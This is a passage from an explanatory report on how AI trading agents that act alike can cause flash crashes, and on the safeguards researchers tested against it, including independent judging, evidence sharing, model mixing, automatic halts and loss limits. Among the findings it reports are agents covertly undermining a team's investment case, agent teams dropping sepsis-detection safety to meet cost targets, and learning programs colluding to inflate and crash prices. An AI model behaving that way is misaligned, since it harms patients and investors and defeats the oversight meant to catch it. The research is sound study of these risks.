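The simulated market runs for one hour, and the stock's true value stays at $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, at its own point in the cycle. It sells or buys with the probabilities that Wang and Saxena measured for its model. Value traders take the other side, buying 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is below $100.

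Wang and Saxena count any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. After the headline about the investigation, flash crashes occurred in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these.

A rough calculation shows why the risk rises so quickly. The headline reaches about 93% of the agents, so in a group of 200, about 187 sell 300 shares each within four minutes, or 233 shares a second. Value traders buy that many when the price is $2.90 below the true value, so if these sales were spread evenly, the price would fall only 2.9%.

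The sales come in bursts because each agent sells all its shares in one order, and several orders can arrive within seconds. The price impact of each share sold also rises, up to fivefold, as the market becomes more volatile. These two features account for the rest of the fall. Groups of 200 agents never caused a flash crash either when they split each sale into four smaller orders or when price impact stayed constant.

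With 400 agents, even a smooth flow would push the price down by about 5.8%, past the threshold. Splitting the orders or holding price impact constant no longer helped, and every run crashed. In the standard version with 400 agents, the agents' owners lost 5.2% compared with investors who kept their shares.

### Selling because the price is falling

The models differed most when there was no headline. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek sold after large falls if its position was already losing money, and did so 89% of the time after a 6% fall. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if the shares had lost value.

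To see how these habits affect a crash, Wang and Saxena simulated a large outside seller, similar to the one in 2010, whose orders alone pushed the price down 9.2%. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the fall grew to 17.3%, which corresponds to a k of about 0.47 in the feedback formula from the previous section. With 800, it reached 23.7%. With 800 Gemini agents, the fall was only 11.6%, and Luna agents had no effect.

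DeepSeek agents could also turn a modest decline into a crash. A smaller seller lowered the price by 2.6% on its own, but with 300 DeepSeek agents present, the market had a flash crash in 94% of runs. These runs included no false news, and the agents did not see each other's actions, but they all responded to the same price.

When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the outside crash deepened to 35.9%. The agents detected the fall sooner and sold before the value traders had absorbed the earlier sales. A faster agent might help its owner sell first, but the group is worse off when all the agents are faster.

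The results for price-driven selling are less certain than those for the headline, because each estimated selling rate comes from only nine answers. Wang and Saxena resampled those answers to test how much the results could vary. For 400 DeepSeek agents in the outside crash, the fall mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. For 800 Gemini agents facing the smaller seller, the share of runs with a flash crash ranged from none to all.

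### What these agent counts mean for real accounts

The simulated agents replay choices that the models made in the snapshot tests, so they can't react to new information. Wang and Saxena checked whether this mattered by letting Luna make fresh decisions during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that its own agents had already moved. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five runs with 400, as it did when the agents replayed earlier choices.

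The size of the market matters more. Selling about $12 million of stock over ten minutes lowers the simulated price by 2.6%, so Wang and Saxena compare the market to that of a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash, which they note is only about 1% of the agentic accounts at Robinhood.

That comparison makes a crash look easier to cause than it would be. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one stock, while the average agentic account at Robinhood holds about $1,700 in total. The 1,500 simulated agents together hold $45 million, or about 18% of the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts in October 2026. Matching that $45 million would take about 27,000 average accounts, each with all its money in the same stock.

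Real agents are also unlikely to share a four-minute rhythm. When each simulated agent had its own interval, between one and ten minutes, the headline led 400 agents to crash the market in only 13% of runs. With 600 agents, the rate was 97%, so using different intervals raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash but did not prevent crashes.

### Shared views and shared selling rules

Wang and Saxena's agents all trade one stock, so their simulation can't show whether selling spreads across the market. Kohli's agents invest clients' money in 20 large American companies, with simulated returns drawn from real ones between 1990 and 2022. These agents are sets of rules, not language models. Each has views about which stocks will do well that partly overlap with other agents' views.

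Many agents also follow automatic risk rules. Half reduce their holdings when the market becomes more volatile than a client's target allows. Three in ten halve their holdings after a client's portfolio falls 15% from its peak. Clients consult their agents more often after large market moves, which increases trading at those times.

Kohli measured how far the agents' trading alone lowered the whole index in the worst 1% of five-day periods. With agents managing 1% of the market, the fall was at least 0.62%. That minimum rose to 1.41% with a 5% share and 2.16% with a 15% share. The fall grows roughly with the square root of the agents' share, so quadrupling the share about doubles the fall.

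Constant monitoring and immediate trading made these falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a traditional automated adviser with the same views. The traditional adviser reviewed each client once a month, on different days for different clients. The comparison is based on three runs and has a wide margin of error.

Shared views had a different effect from shared risk rules. An agent that comes to prefer one stock usually sells another to buy it, so a shared view moves money between companies without much net selling. Risk rules make agents sell shares and hold cash, which lowers the whole market if many agents' rules respond to the same rise in volatility.

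When Kohli made agents act more strongly on their views, the largest five-day moves they caused in single stocks grew from 3.9% to 4.85%, but the falls they caused in the whole index hardly changed. This supports the idea that shared views can crowd trades into individual stocks.

The evidence that using more providers would reduce this crowding is much weaker. Spreading clients across ten equal providers changed the largest single-stock moves by +1% or −3%, depending on how strongly agents acted on their views, and both figures were within the margin of error. The effect is small partly because Kohli assumes a large overlap between different providers' models, which switching providers does not remove.

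Concentration even seemed to make index falls slightly smaller in some versions, because of the square-root rule for price impact. Suppose agents buy four units of stock A, raising its price by 2, and sell four of stock B, lowering its price by 2. A risk rule then makes them sell one extra unit of each. A is then up by √3, or 1.73, and B is down by √5, or 2.24, so the average price has fallen by only 0.25. Without the earlier trades, both stocks would have fallen by 1. If impact were proportional to sales, the average fall would be 1 in both cases.

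The results therefore depend heavily on the impact rule. When Kohli assumed proportional impact and gave every agent the risk rules, the worst falls were 3.1% with the agents at 5% of the market and 10.5% with them at 20%.

Kohli also added agents to the actual returns from seven periods of market stress. With 10% of the market, the agents would have deepened the 2020 fall of 39.7% by 8.6 percentage points. They would have made the 2008 fall about 1.5 points smaller, because they sold early in a long decline and began buying again before the bottom. Their selling did the most harm when the market fell quickly.

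All these shares of the market are far larger than the sums that AI agents are known to manage today.

### Speculators that exploit trend-followers

A market can also become fragile when AI agents understand it well. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes experiments that Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which reinforcement-learning programs act as speculators who receive information about an asset's value. Each program learns by trial and error which action earns the most in each situation.

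In a simple version, the programs learned, without communicating, to trade less on their information than competing speculators would, which kept their profits high and left prices less accurate. In quiet markets, each learned that trading more would move the price past a threshold and lead the others to trade aggressively in response. In very noisy markets, they became too cautious after a few bad results, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity".

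More advanced programs, which could plan ahead, learned to create bubbles. After good news, they bought heavily at the same time and pushed the price above the asset's true value. Trend-followers, who buy when prices rise, pushed it higher still. The advanced programs then sold together at a profit, in what Goldstein's slides call a "crash-like reversal".

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why this kind of cooperation is hard to sustain. Once the price is far above its true value, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others have little power to punish a speculator that stops cooperating. The programs nevertheless learned price-triggered rules that kept them coordinated. They settled on destabilising strategies when there was a lot of trend-following to exploit.

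The speculators' trades are correlated because trading together is profitable. This can happen even if none of them holds a false belief or defers to a common source, so checking the news more carefully would not prevent this kind of crash.

The traders whom speculators exploit might include agents built on language models. Wang and Saxena's DeepSeek agents sold after prices fell, so a group of speculators could push a price down, wait for such agents to sell, and buy the shares cheaply. Dou's theory covers this kind of bubble in reverse, but the experiments did not include language models.

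Goldstein argues that the results of such experiments should apply well to real markets, because the programs can't distinguish a laboratory from the real world. One common objection to experiments on people therefore doesn't apply. But the programs learned in a market the researchers designed, and real rivals and market rules may change before a program has time to learn such a strategy.

### Why agreement can steady a market or break it

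The simulations suggest that agreement is safest when agents trade less as the price approaches the asset's true value. Ross and colleagues' agents did this when they had accurate information. Wang and Saxena's agents had no estimate of value, so those that sold on the headline kept selling no matter how far the price fell. Kohli's risk rules don't take value into account either, nor do Dou and Goldstein's trend-followers.

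A crash can happen even when the news is accurate. Wang and Saxena simulated true bad news that lowered a stock's value by 8%. The agents were right to think the stock was worth less, but 400 of them pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below its new value. The agents' owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than investors who kept their shares.

How quickly buyers arrive also matters in these markets. When Wang and Saxena doubled demand from value traders, 200 DeepSeek agents no longer caused a crash after the headline, but when they halved it, 200 agents caused a crash every time. Dou's theory likewise relies on limits to arbitrage traders' ability to correct the price.

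The researchers mostly fixed these other traders' behaviour in advance, which is a serious gap. If AI agents regularly sold too much after bad headlines, professional traders would learn to expect it. Some would wait with money ready to buy, which would make crashes smaller. Others might sell before the agents did and buy back later, as traders did ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987. Kohli acknowledges that such traders could change the results in either direction.

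### Whether it matters how many models there are

The studies appear to disagree about model concentration. Ross and colleagues argue that using more providers doesn't address the main problem, because capable models from different companies act alike. Kohli finds that concentration has no clear effect on market-wide falls but greatly increases the damage when one provider fails. Wang and Saxena find that mixing models helps in one kind of crash but not in another.

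Where the mistake starts explains much of the disagreement. If it starts in a common source that every model treats as reliable, using different models helps little. A market of 200 agents, split equally among Wang and Saxena's three models, still crashed in 92% of runs after the headline about the investigation. Kohli likewise found that a false signal sent to every provider lowered the index by about 1.2–1.3%, whether one provider dominated or ten had equal shares.

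If a mistake starts inside one provider, that provider's share of clients determines how many agents make it. In Kohli's model, the same false signal lowered the index by 1.05% when it affected only a provider with 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it affected only one with 10%.

When a falling price starts the selling, which models the agents use seems to matter more than how many different ones they use. In Wang and Saxena's outside crash, the agents deepened the fall to 17.3% when they all used DeepSeek, 10.8% with Gemini and 9.2% with Luna, an average of 12.4%. With a mixture of the three models, 400 agents deepened it to 12.8%. The mixture did better than DeepSeek alone but worse than Luna alone and slightly worse than the average, so these results don't show a benefit from diversity itself.

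A market made up only of Luna agents has the highest possible concentration. The false Associated Press tweet had no effect on this market, but after the fake Emulex press release, 200 Luna agents crashed it in 92% of runs.

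## Safeguards that make agents more independent

Even the most cautious model didn't always prevent a crash in the simulated markets. Several proposals aim instead to keep agents' judgements independent. Researchers have tested most of these proposals on quizzes, puzzles and software tasks, where wrong answers don't affect prices.

### Judging before seeing what others think

The simplest safeguard is to have each agent record its answer before it sees any other agent's. *POIROT* (2026) tests this with teams of AI agents that try to work out which part of their own system caused a failure. One team is an automated investment firm of twelve agents, including a news analyst and a risk manager. The researchers planted one fault at a time, such as an invented corporate scandal in the news analyst's report. Every agent wrote its own account of what had gone wrong, and the agents then voted, either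 immediately or after reading a summary of all the accounts.

Reading the summary lowered the accuracy of the firm's verdicts from about 85% to 36% with a DeepSeek model, from 83% to 34% with the larger of two open OpenAI models, and from 67% to 54% with the smaller one. Unanimous votes rose from at most 4% of cases to between 30% and 55%.

Much of the loss came from a harmless oddity in one data feed, which contained financial results from after the simulated date. Most of the accounts mentioned it. After reading the summary, many agents added the analyst who used that feed to their suspects, so this innocent analyst got as many votes as the culprit. The voting rules probably made this worse, because an agent could accuse several components at once. The loss might have been smaller if each agent could name only one.

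In the other two settings, a rehabilitation clinic and a collection of short failure logs, reading the summary also made votes more uniform but didn't significantly change accuracy. With the larger OpenAI model on the failure logs, the share of individual votes that were exactly right rose from 20% to 36%, but the group's verdicts hardly improved.

Letting the agents question one another afterwards still left the investment firm's accuracy 17 to 35 percentage points lower than when its agents voted first.

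Discussion can also overturn correct private answers. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, had groups of three small models solve logic puzzles alone and then discuss them. Discussion raised the average score by 10 to 18 points out of 100 when none of the three had the right answer, but lowered it by 10.5 points when all three did. Groups that start with a perfect score can only get worse, but these groups had no good reason to change their answers. Keeping the private answers on file would at least let a user see that the group had changed its answers.

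### Hiding early choices from some agents

Agents arrive at a trading platform over time, so the platform can't collect everyone's answers at once. It could instead hide popularity counts from the first arrivals, since visible counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. *Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2000) studies a policy much like Banerjee's, in which some agents, the "guinea pigs", have to decide early.

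Even a large group needs few guinea pigs, because the best number grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, according to *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017). With the 70% signals from the worked example, total mistakes are lowest with about 15 guinea pigs among 100 agents, 39 among 1,000 and 63 among 10,000. In the group of 1,000, about 12 of the 39 guinea pigs choose wrongly, but the expected number of wrong choices in the whole group falls from about 155 without guinea pigs to 15 with them.

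Hiding choices at random can work too. *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) proves that when agents see earlier choices only through a well-chosen random network, the number of wrong agents also grows with the logarithm of the group's size, rather than in proportion to it as happens when everyone sees all earlier choices.

Even an ideal policy would allow some herding. In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) work out how agents should behave to benefit everyone, including those who choose later. Agents following this policy herd only when the evidence is stronger than selfish agents would require. Beyond some point, an agent who makes another independent choice loses more than the others gain from the information.

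The main obstacle is that agents acting as guinea pigs bear the losses from bad choices, while others use the information they produce. A company that runs all its own agents can assign some of them this role, but a broker's customers would have no reason to volunteer. The broker could instead delay showing popularity figures for new products, though customers might then get the figures elsewhere.

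Hiding the counts may also matter less when agents mainly talk to one another, as they did in the round-table test in *The PIMMUR Principles*. Herding disappeared in some versions of that test.

### Passing on evidence instead of verdicts

In cascade theory, agents that can see the evidence behind earlier choices don't get stuck on a wrong one. AI agents do less well in practice, partly because they don't always share or use what they know.

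*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks in which each agent held different clues and only the combined clues pointed to the right answer. In each round, an agent could post a recommendation and share one clue. The researchers also asked each agent for its answer in a separate private query, to see whether it differed from its public recommendation.

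Their mathematical model shows when a small minority with the right answer can win over the group. An agent in the minority states the majority's answer with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it speaks up, open disagreement corrects other agents at a net rate γ (corrections minus new errors). The minority grows if (1−c)γ is greater than ca, which means that c must be below:

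γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the right answer can spread when agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If agents adopt the majority's answer more readily, so that a is 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

As the model predicts, discussion helped less when agents hid disagreement more often relative to this limit. Agents spoke up more when told to answer honestly and less when told to value cohesion. But when Mansuri and colleagues forced four language models to state their private answers, only GPT-4o mini benefited, because the other three already gave the same answer in public and in private.

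Reasoning models, by contrast, often voiced disagreement, but they also readily adopted the majority's answer and mostly shared clues that supported their own. Telling them to be honest doesn't fix this, but a stricter format might, such as one that requires each agent to list the strongest evidence against its recommendation.

Trading agents with different owners have a reason to keep their evidence secret, so evidence sharing is more realistic inside one firm than across a market.

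### Tracing claims to their origin

Agents that share evidence still need to avoid counting it twice. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sound or in trouble, and then ten agents warn that it is in trouble. If each warning rests on a separate signal that is right 70% of the time, the odds that the company is in trouble are about 4,800 to 1. If all ten read the same report, the odds are only 7 to 3. If eight read one report and the other two have separate sources, the three independent signals give odds of about 13 to 1.

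This correction requires a record of the document each claim came from, and agents have to keep that record when they summarise. Direct tests of this on AI agents are hard to find. Such records might have helped the investment firm in *POIROT*, where many agents had noticed the same oddity in the same data feed. With them, the firm could have counted those mentions as one observation.

Tracing can miss hidden connections, such as two reporters who relied on the same unnamed official. It also doesn't show whether the original report is true. An agent that learns ten warnings came from one report may still sell because of that report.

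### When a mixed group beats the best model

Mixing models helps when their errors differ and the weaker ones aren't much worse than the best. Suppose an investor can value shares with one strong model, whose typical error is $10, or average its estimates with those of two weaker models, whose typical error is $15. (A typical error here is the square root of the error variance, and all three models are right on average.) The better choice depends on how strongly the models' errors correlate:

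| Correlation between any two models | Strong model alone | Equal average of all three | Best possible weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $7.80 | $7.30 |
| 0.2 | $10.00 | $9.20 | $8.50 |
| 0.4 | $10.00 | $10.40 | $9.40 |
| 0.59 | $10.00 | $11.40 | $9.90 |

The equal average is better only if the correlation is below one-third. Studies described earlier found correlations of 0.40 and 0.59 between different models, and at those levels the investor does better using the strong model alone or giving it most of the weight. At 0.59, the best weighting gives the two weaker models only 11% combined, and including them reduces the error by about seven cents. Finding the best weights requires reliable estimates of each model's accuracy and of the correlations, which few users have.

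If the other two models were as good as the strong one, averaging all three equally would cut the error to about $8.50, even at a correlation of 0.59. In this example, the quality of the added models matters as much as how different they are.

A mixture of models can also make a market's average valuation more accurate while leaving most users with less accurate valuations of their own. Suppose the correlation is 0.2, a third of all agents use each model, and copies of a model make identical errors. The market's average valuation is off by $9.20, instead of $10 if everyone used the strong model. But the two-thirds of customers with the weaker models have a typical error of $15, so each would rather switch to the strong model.

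Tak and colleagues found a similar pattern in groups of models solving puzzles. Groups of three copies of the weakest model, Qwen3-4B, finished with an average score of 0.70, while mixed groups with two copies of it scored 0.76. For the strongest model, gpt-oss-20b, three copies scored 0.86 and mixed groups with two copies scored 0.84. No mixed group matched three copies of the strongest model on average. The mixed groups differed in their members' ability as well as their variety, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of variety.

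Mixing models seemed to work by producing more varied first answers. Once Tak and colleagues accounted for that variety, the number of different models had no remaining effect. They suggest that different prompts or roles could produce varied answers without several models. This may work for puzzles, but it looks less promising for estimating values, where repeated answers from one model shared most of their error.

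### What different data and methods can add

Models can also differ in the data they learn from. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how much independence a developer can get from a single dataset. They study the chance that several models all get the same case wrong, as when every bank rejects a creditworthy borrower.

Some shared errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose 1% of borrowers are creditworthy but have an unusual work history. A dataset of 100 random borrowers has a 37% chance of including nobody from this group. If it includes none, every model trained on it may reject such borrowers, whether there are two models or fifty. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 460 borrowers. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this, extra models can't make up for missing data.

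Other errors depend on random choices made during training, and training several models on the same data can help with these. The proof requires that, for any fixed set of random choices, changing the dataset almost never changes a model's answer about a case. Suppose one model is wrong about a borrower 10% of the time, and two datasets lead to different answers only 1% of the time. Then, for at least 90% of datasets, the chance that three models are all wrong is at most 2.7%. Training the three models on separate datasets lowers this chance to 0.1% but requires three times as much data.

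A developer with a fixed amount of data can also split it between models, though each model then has less to learn from. For some learning problems, two models trained on separate halves have a lower worst-case rate of joint error than one model trained on all the data and used twice.

These results cover yes-or-no classification, and it is unclear how far they apply to language models trained on much of the same public text. They also concern cases where *every* model is wrong. Looking at those cases is right for a borrower who needs only one bank to approve a loan, but a market can crash when most, but not all, of its agents are wrong.

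Software engineers found the same problem decades ago. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of 27 programs that people at two universities had written independently to the same specification. Individually, the programs were very reliable. But in a million tests, two or more failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Using different methods has a similar limit when the methods share inputs. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes 21 AI agents that each build an investment portfolio in a different way, then criticise and vote on one another's proposals. One agent's job is to disagree by building the portfolio that differs most from the average of the others, while keeping at least 75% of the best available ratio of return to risk.

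But all 21 agents receive the same forecasts of returns and risks. An error in the return forecasts affects every method except simple ones that don't use them, such as putting equal amounts in every asset. Ang and colleagues illustrate the system with a single run, which doesn't show whether the dissenting agent improves decisions.

Adding model providers protects against one provider's failure but not against a false report that every model believes, as the simulated markets showed.

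### Teaching agents to resist the majority

Developers could also tell agents to stand by their own judgement. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested the drawbacks of this in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then again after reading that several peers all disagreed with them.

Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is how often it corrects a wrong answer when its peers are right. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the models had a resistance of 75% and a receptivity of 60% before receiving any special instructions.

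Instructions that raised resistance lowered receptivity, usually by more. The strongest, called Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo wrote another instruction to avoid this tradeoff, telling models to change their answer only for a reason they could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. A model that can't check an answer can't tell a right majority from a wrong one, so an instruction can only make it more or less likely to follow either.

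With these figures, Reflection improves accuracy only if the agent is right and its peers are wrong at least about twice as often as the reverse. Suppose an agent disagrees with a unanimous group 1,000 times and is right in 300 of those cases. Reflection would preserve about 24 right answers but prevent about 107 corrections. Reflection makes more sense when an agent expects attackers to control its peers.

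Asking models to reason step by step raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in subjects where they could derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics. It made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing the overall results, which weakens the finding, though a person who didn't know about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

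This helps explain why Mansuri and colleagues found that groups gained *more* from discussion with reasoning turned off. In their tasks, the clues were spread across the group, so most agents couldn't derive the answer alone. Reasoning seems to help when an agent has enough information to check the majority's view for itself.

A trading agent can often check a valuation against a company's accounts, but it can't tell by reasoning alone whether regulators have opened an investigation, so it has to look that up. Hussain and Nielbo expect search and other tools to improve both resistance and receptivity, but they didn't test this. Search adds little if it leads every agent to the same false report.

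Adding a devil's advocate, another popular remedy, had almost no effect. In this test the advocate gave a second wrong answer, and on MMLU it lowered resistance in 14 of the 23 models. When a single peer gave the right answer, conformity was 15.3%, down from 22.8%. The content of the disagreement seems to matter more than its presence, which is a reason for caution about designs like the portfolio agent whose job is to differ from the rest.

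These tests used scripted peers and only one wording per condition. The models were fairly small, with 14 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so leading models may respond differently.

Training could change an agent's behaviour more deeply than a prompt. Hussain and Nielbo cite evidence that suitable training data make models less likely to give in to users who are wrong, but they note that researchers haven't measured whether this also makes models ignore good corrections.

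### Adding reviewers

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that adding a second agent as a safeguard to check the first agent's work often doesn't help. They asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model.

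The teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about 5 points for two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

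Giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole program worked better. This safety lead could change any programmer's files. Averaged across the models, adding a lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32.

Agents in the ordinary teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. In a second task, building a news recommender, the lead and the specification together were again the most reliable remedy, but the same behaviours explained less of the gap.

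These gains cost money because the safety score rewards caution. A program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis but costs $4,000 per patient. The study shows how to make a team behave more like a single careful agent, but that doesn't necessarily make its judgements more independent. In a trading firm, a safety lead might notice that every agent is selling because of one headline. If the lead runs on the same model and believes the headline too, it will probably let them continue.

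Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore advises organisations to test agreement between agents instead of trusting it, and to treat unanimity in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign. It also recommends checks that work in different ways, such as human review, fixed rules and AI judges with different training histories. For example, a fixed rule might block any order above a certain size until a person approves it. Such a rule can be crude, but it applies even if a language model misreads the news.

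One way to test agreement is to plant known errors and count how often all the reviewers miss the same one. If three reviewers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, all three should miss only 0.8%. If all three miss the same 15%, the second and third reviewers add very little. The planted faults in *POIROT* exposed a similar weakness. One faulty agent was supposed to argue for an investment but quietly undermined the case, and the other agents correctly identified it in only 3 of 51 runs.

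## Safeguards that limit the damage when agents act alike

Agents that check one another can still all make the same mistake. Other safeguards are meant to keep the agents' trades from causing a crash when this happens. These safeguards either lower k, the further fall that each 1% fall triggers, or slow the selling so that buyers have time to arrive.

### A halt that doesn't wait for the model

Wang and Saxena added several controls to their simulated market, and an automatic halt worked best. When the price falls unusually far within a minute, a simple program blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes without using the language model. The trigger is a fall of three times the standard deviation of price changes in a calm minute, or about 20 cents on a $100 share by a rough calculation from the simulation's settings.

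With 400 agents, the halt cut the average fall after the false headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The first few sales trigger the halt, which stops the other agents from placing their orders. The figures cover the whole simulated hour, so selling after the halt didn't cause a later crash.

The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents under each control. The previous section on simulated markets describes the two outside sellers.

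| Control | False headline | Smaller outside seller | Large outside seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit that stops trading | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The halt has to work without the model because the model is slow. TradingAgents, a widely used open-source design, took more than four minutes to decide even in its fastest configuration. Faster models wouldn't solve the problem, since agents that decided every minute made the large crash much worse. Combining the halt with loss limits kept that crash at 9.2% even with the faster agents.

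False alarms are the main drawback. In an hour without a shock, 400 DeepSeek agents set off 0.6 halts on average and 400 Gemini agents set off 2.4. Each halt lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents would spend about 24 minutes of the hour halted. Raising the trigger to five standard deviations reduced the false halts to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Combined with the loss limits, the higher trigger still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

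A sensitive trigger is also easier to manipulate. In the calm simulated market, selling about 500 shares at once, worth $50,000, would lower the price by 20 cents. Someone could do this to freeze every agent, including those about to buy. None of the three shocks Wang and Saxena simulated involves such an attack.

### Limits that stop trading and limits that sell

Wang and Saxena's loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. The limit calculates losses from the broker's prices, so a false report can't distort the result. A separate cap prevents the agent from holding more than 300 shares.

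These limits stopped the agents from deepening the large crash and removed most of the agents' effect on the smaller one. They worked less well after the false headline because agents sold before they had lost anything, and the market still crashed in 6% of those runs.

A stop-loss order has the same 3% trigger but sells the shares, and it had the opposite effect. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' orders, and those sales triggered more.

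The simulation's price rule explains why the collapse was so deep. The 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, and in a calm market each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004. Selling all the shares at once would lower it by $48, and each sale lowers the price more as the market becomes more volatile. The 50 runs that avoided the collapse were probably those that paired Luna agents with the smaller seller. Luna doesn't sell in response to price changes, and that seller alone lowers the price by 2.6%, too little to trigger a 3% stop.

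Adding the automatic halt didn't help, because stop-loss orders bypass it. With both in place, the large outside crash still became a collapse in all 150 runs.

Real stop-loss orders would probably do less damage than the simulated ones. The simulated agents all have the same 3% trigger and apparently the same purchase price, while real customers buy at different times and choose different limits. The result is still a reason not to give every agent the same stop-loss by default.

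A limit that only stops trading protects investors less when a price keeps falling for good reason. In Wang and Saxena's simulation of accurate bad news, the halt and loss limits kept investors from selling far below the stock's new value, because the price settled within 0.1% of it. But that simulation had a single drop, and in a decline lasting months, like that of 2008, an investor whose agent couldn't sell would keep losing money.

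### Requiring a second source

Agents that had to find a second source before acting on a headline did not act on the false one. This result follows from the set-up, in which no second source confirmed the report. The rule made no difference when an outside seller started the crash, because the agents were then reacting to the price.

Corroboration can fail if another outlet copies the first. Wang and Saxena simulated this by letting the headline get past the check for some agents. The market crashed in 80–100% of runs when the headline got past a quarter of 800 agents, and in 88% of runs when it got past half of 400. In both cases about 200 agents were free to act, and in runs without any check, 200 agents were usually enough to cause a crash. When the halt and loss limits were added, the market never crashed in runs where half the agents were fooled.

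Checking only the source's name would be even weaker. The real hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so all of them would probably have passed that check.

### Why the exchange pause misses the fall

American exchanges already pause trading in individual stocks after sharp price moves, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's version, which follows the rule for large stocks, a stock's price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

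The false headline did not trigger a pause in any of 300 runs, with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

Suppose a price starts to drop suddenly from $100 toward $92. The five-minute average is still close to $100, so the lower limit is about $95. The price gets stuck there, and trading soon pauses. If the price instead slides evenly to $92 over four minutes, the average falls to $96.80 and the limit to $91.96. The price stays just above the limit, so trading continues.

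The limit still slightly reduced the fall after the headline, to 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents. It helped more in the large outside crash, where prices moved faster. Trading paused about twice per run there, and the fall was 12.9% instead of 17.3%.

Exchange pauses may still be useful despite these results. The rule aims to interrupt sudden moves, and a slower fall gives buyers more time. Wang and Saxena also tested the rule for large stocks in a market about as thin as a small stock's. But a broker that can see its agents' orders could act well before an exchange that watches only the price.

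### Varying the rules and slowing the trades

Halts act after selling has started, but Kohli also tested ways to make agents less likely to sell together in the first place. Each test compares two versions of the same simulated market, with identical clients, views and underlying returns. Agents manage 5% of the market, and about 80% of them use the same model provider.

The table shows how each measure changed the worst five-day index falls that the agents caused. The last column shows the change in clients' annual returns after allowing for risk and trading costs.

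| Measure | Change in worst falls | Change in clients' returns, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% | +0.03 |
| Advice that varies more between clients | +6% | +0.41 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Different risk-rule settings for each client | −52% | −0.02 |
| Cap on agents' total trading | −35% | 0.00 |
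| The last three together | −63% | +0.36 |

Using ten equal providers had no detectable effect (margin of error ±5 percentage points). The shared risk rules still required agents on different models to sell at the same time.

Random noise made the agents disagree, but it also made each agent change its decisions often. They replaced the equivalent of their whole portfolio about 11 times a year, compared with about once in the standard version, and their clients paid for the extra trades.

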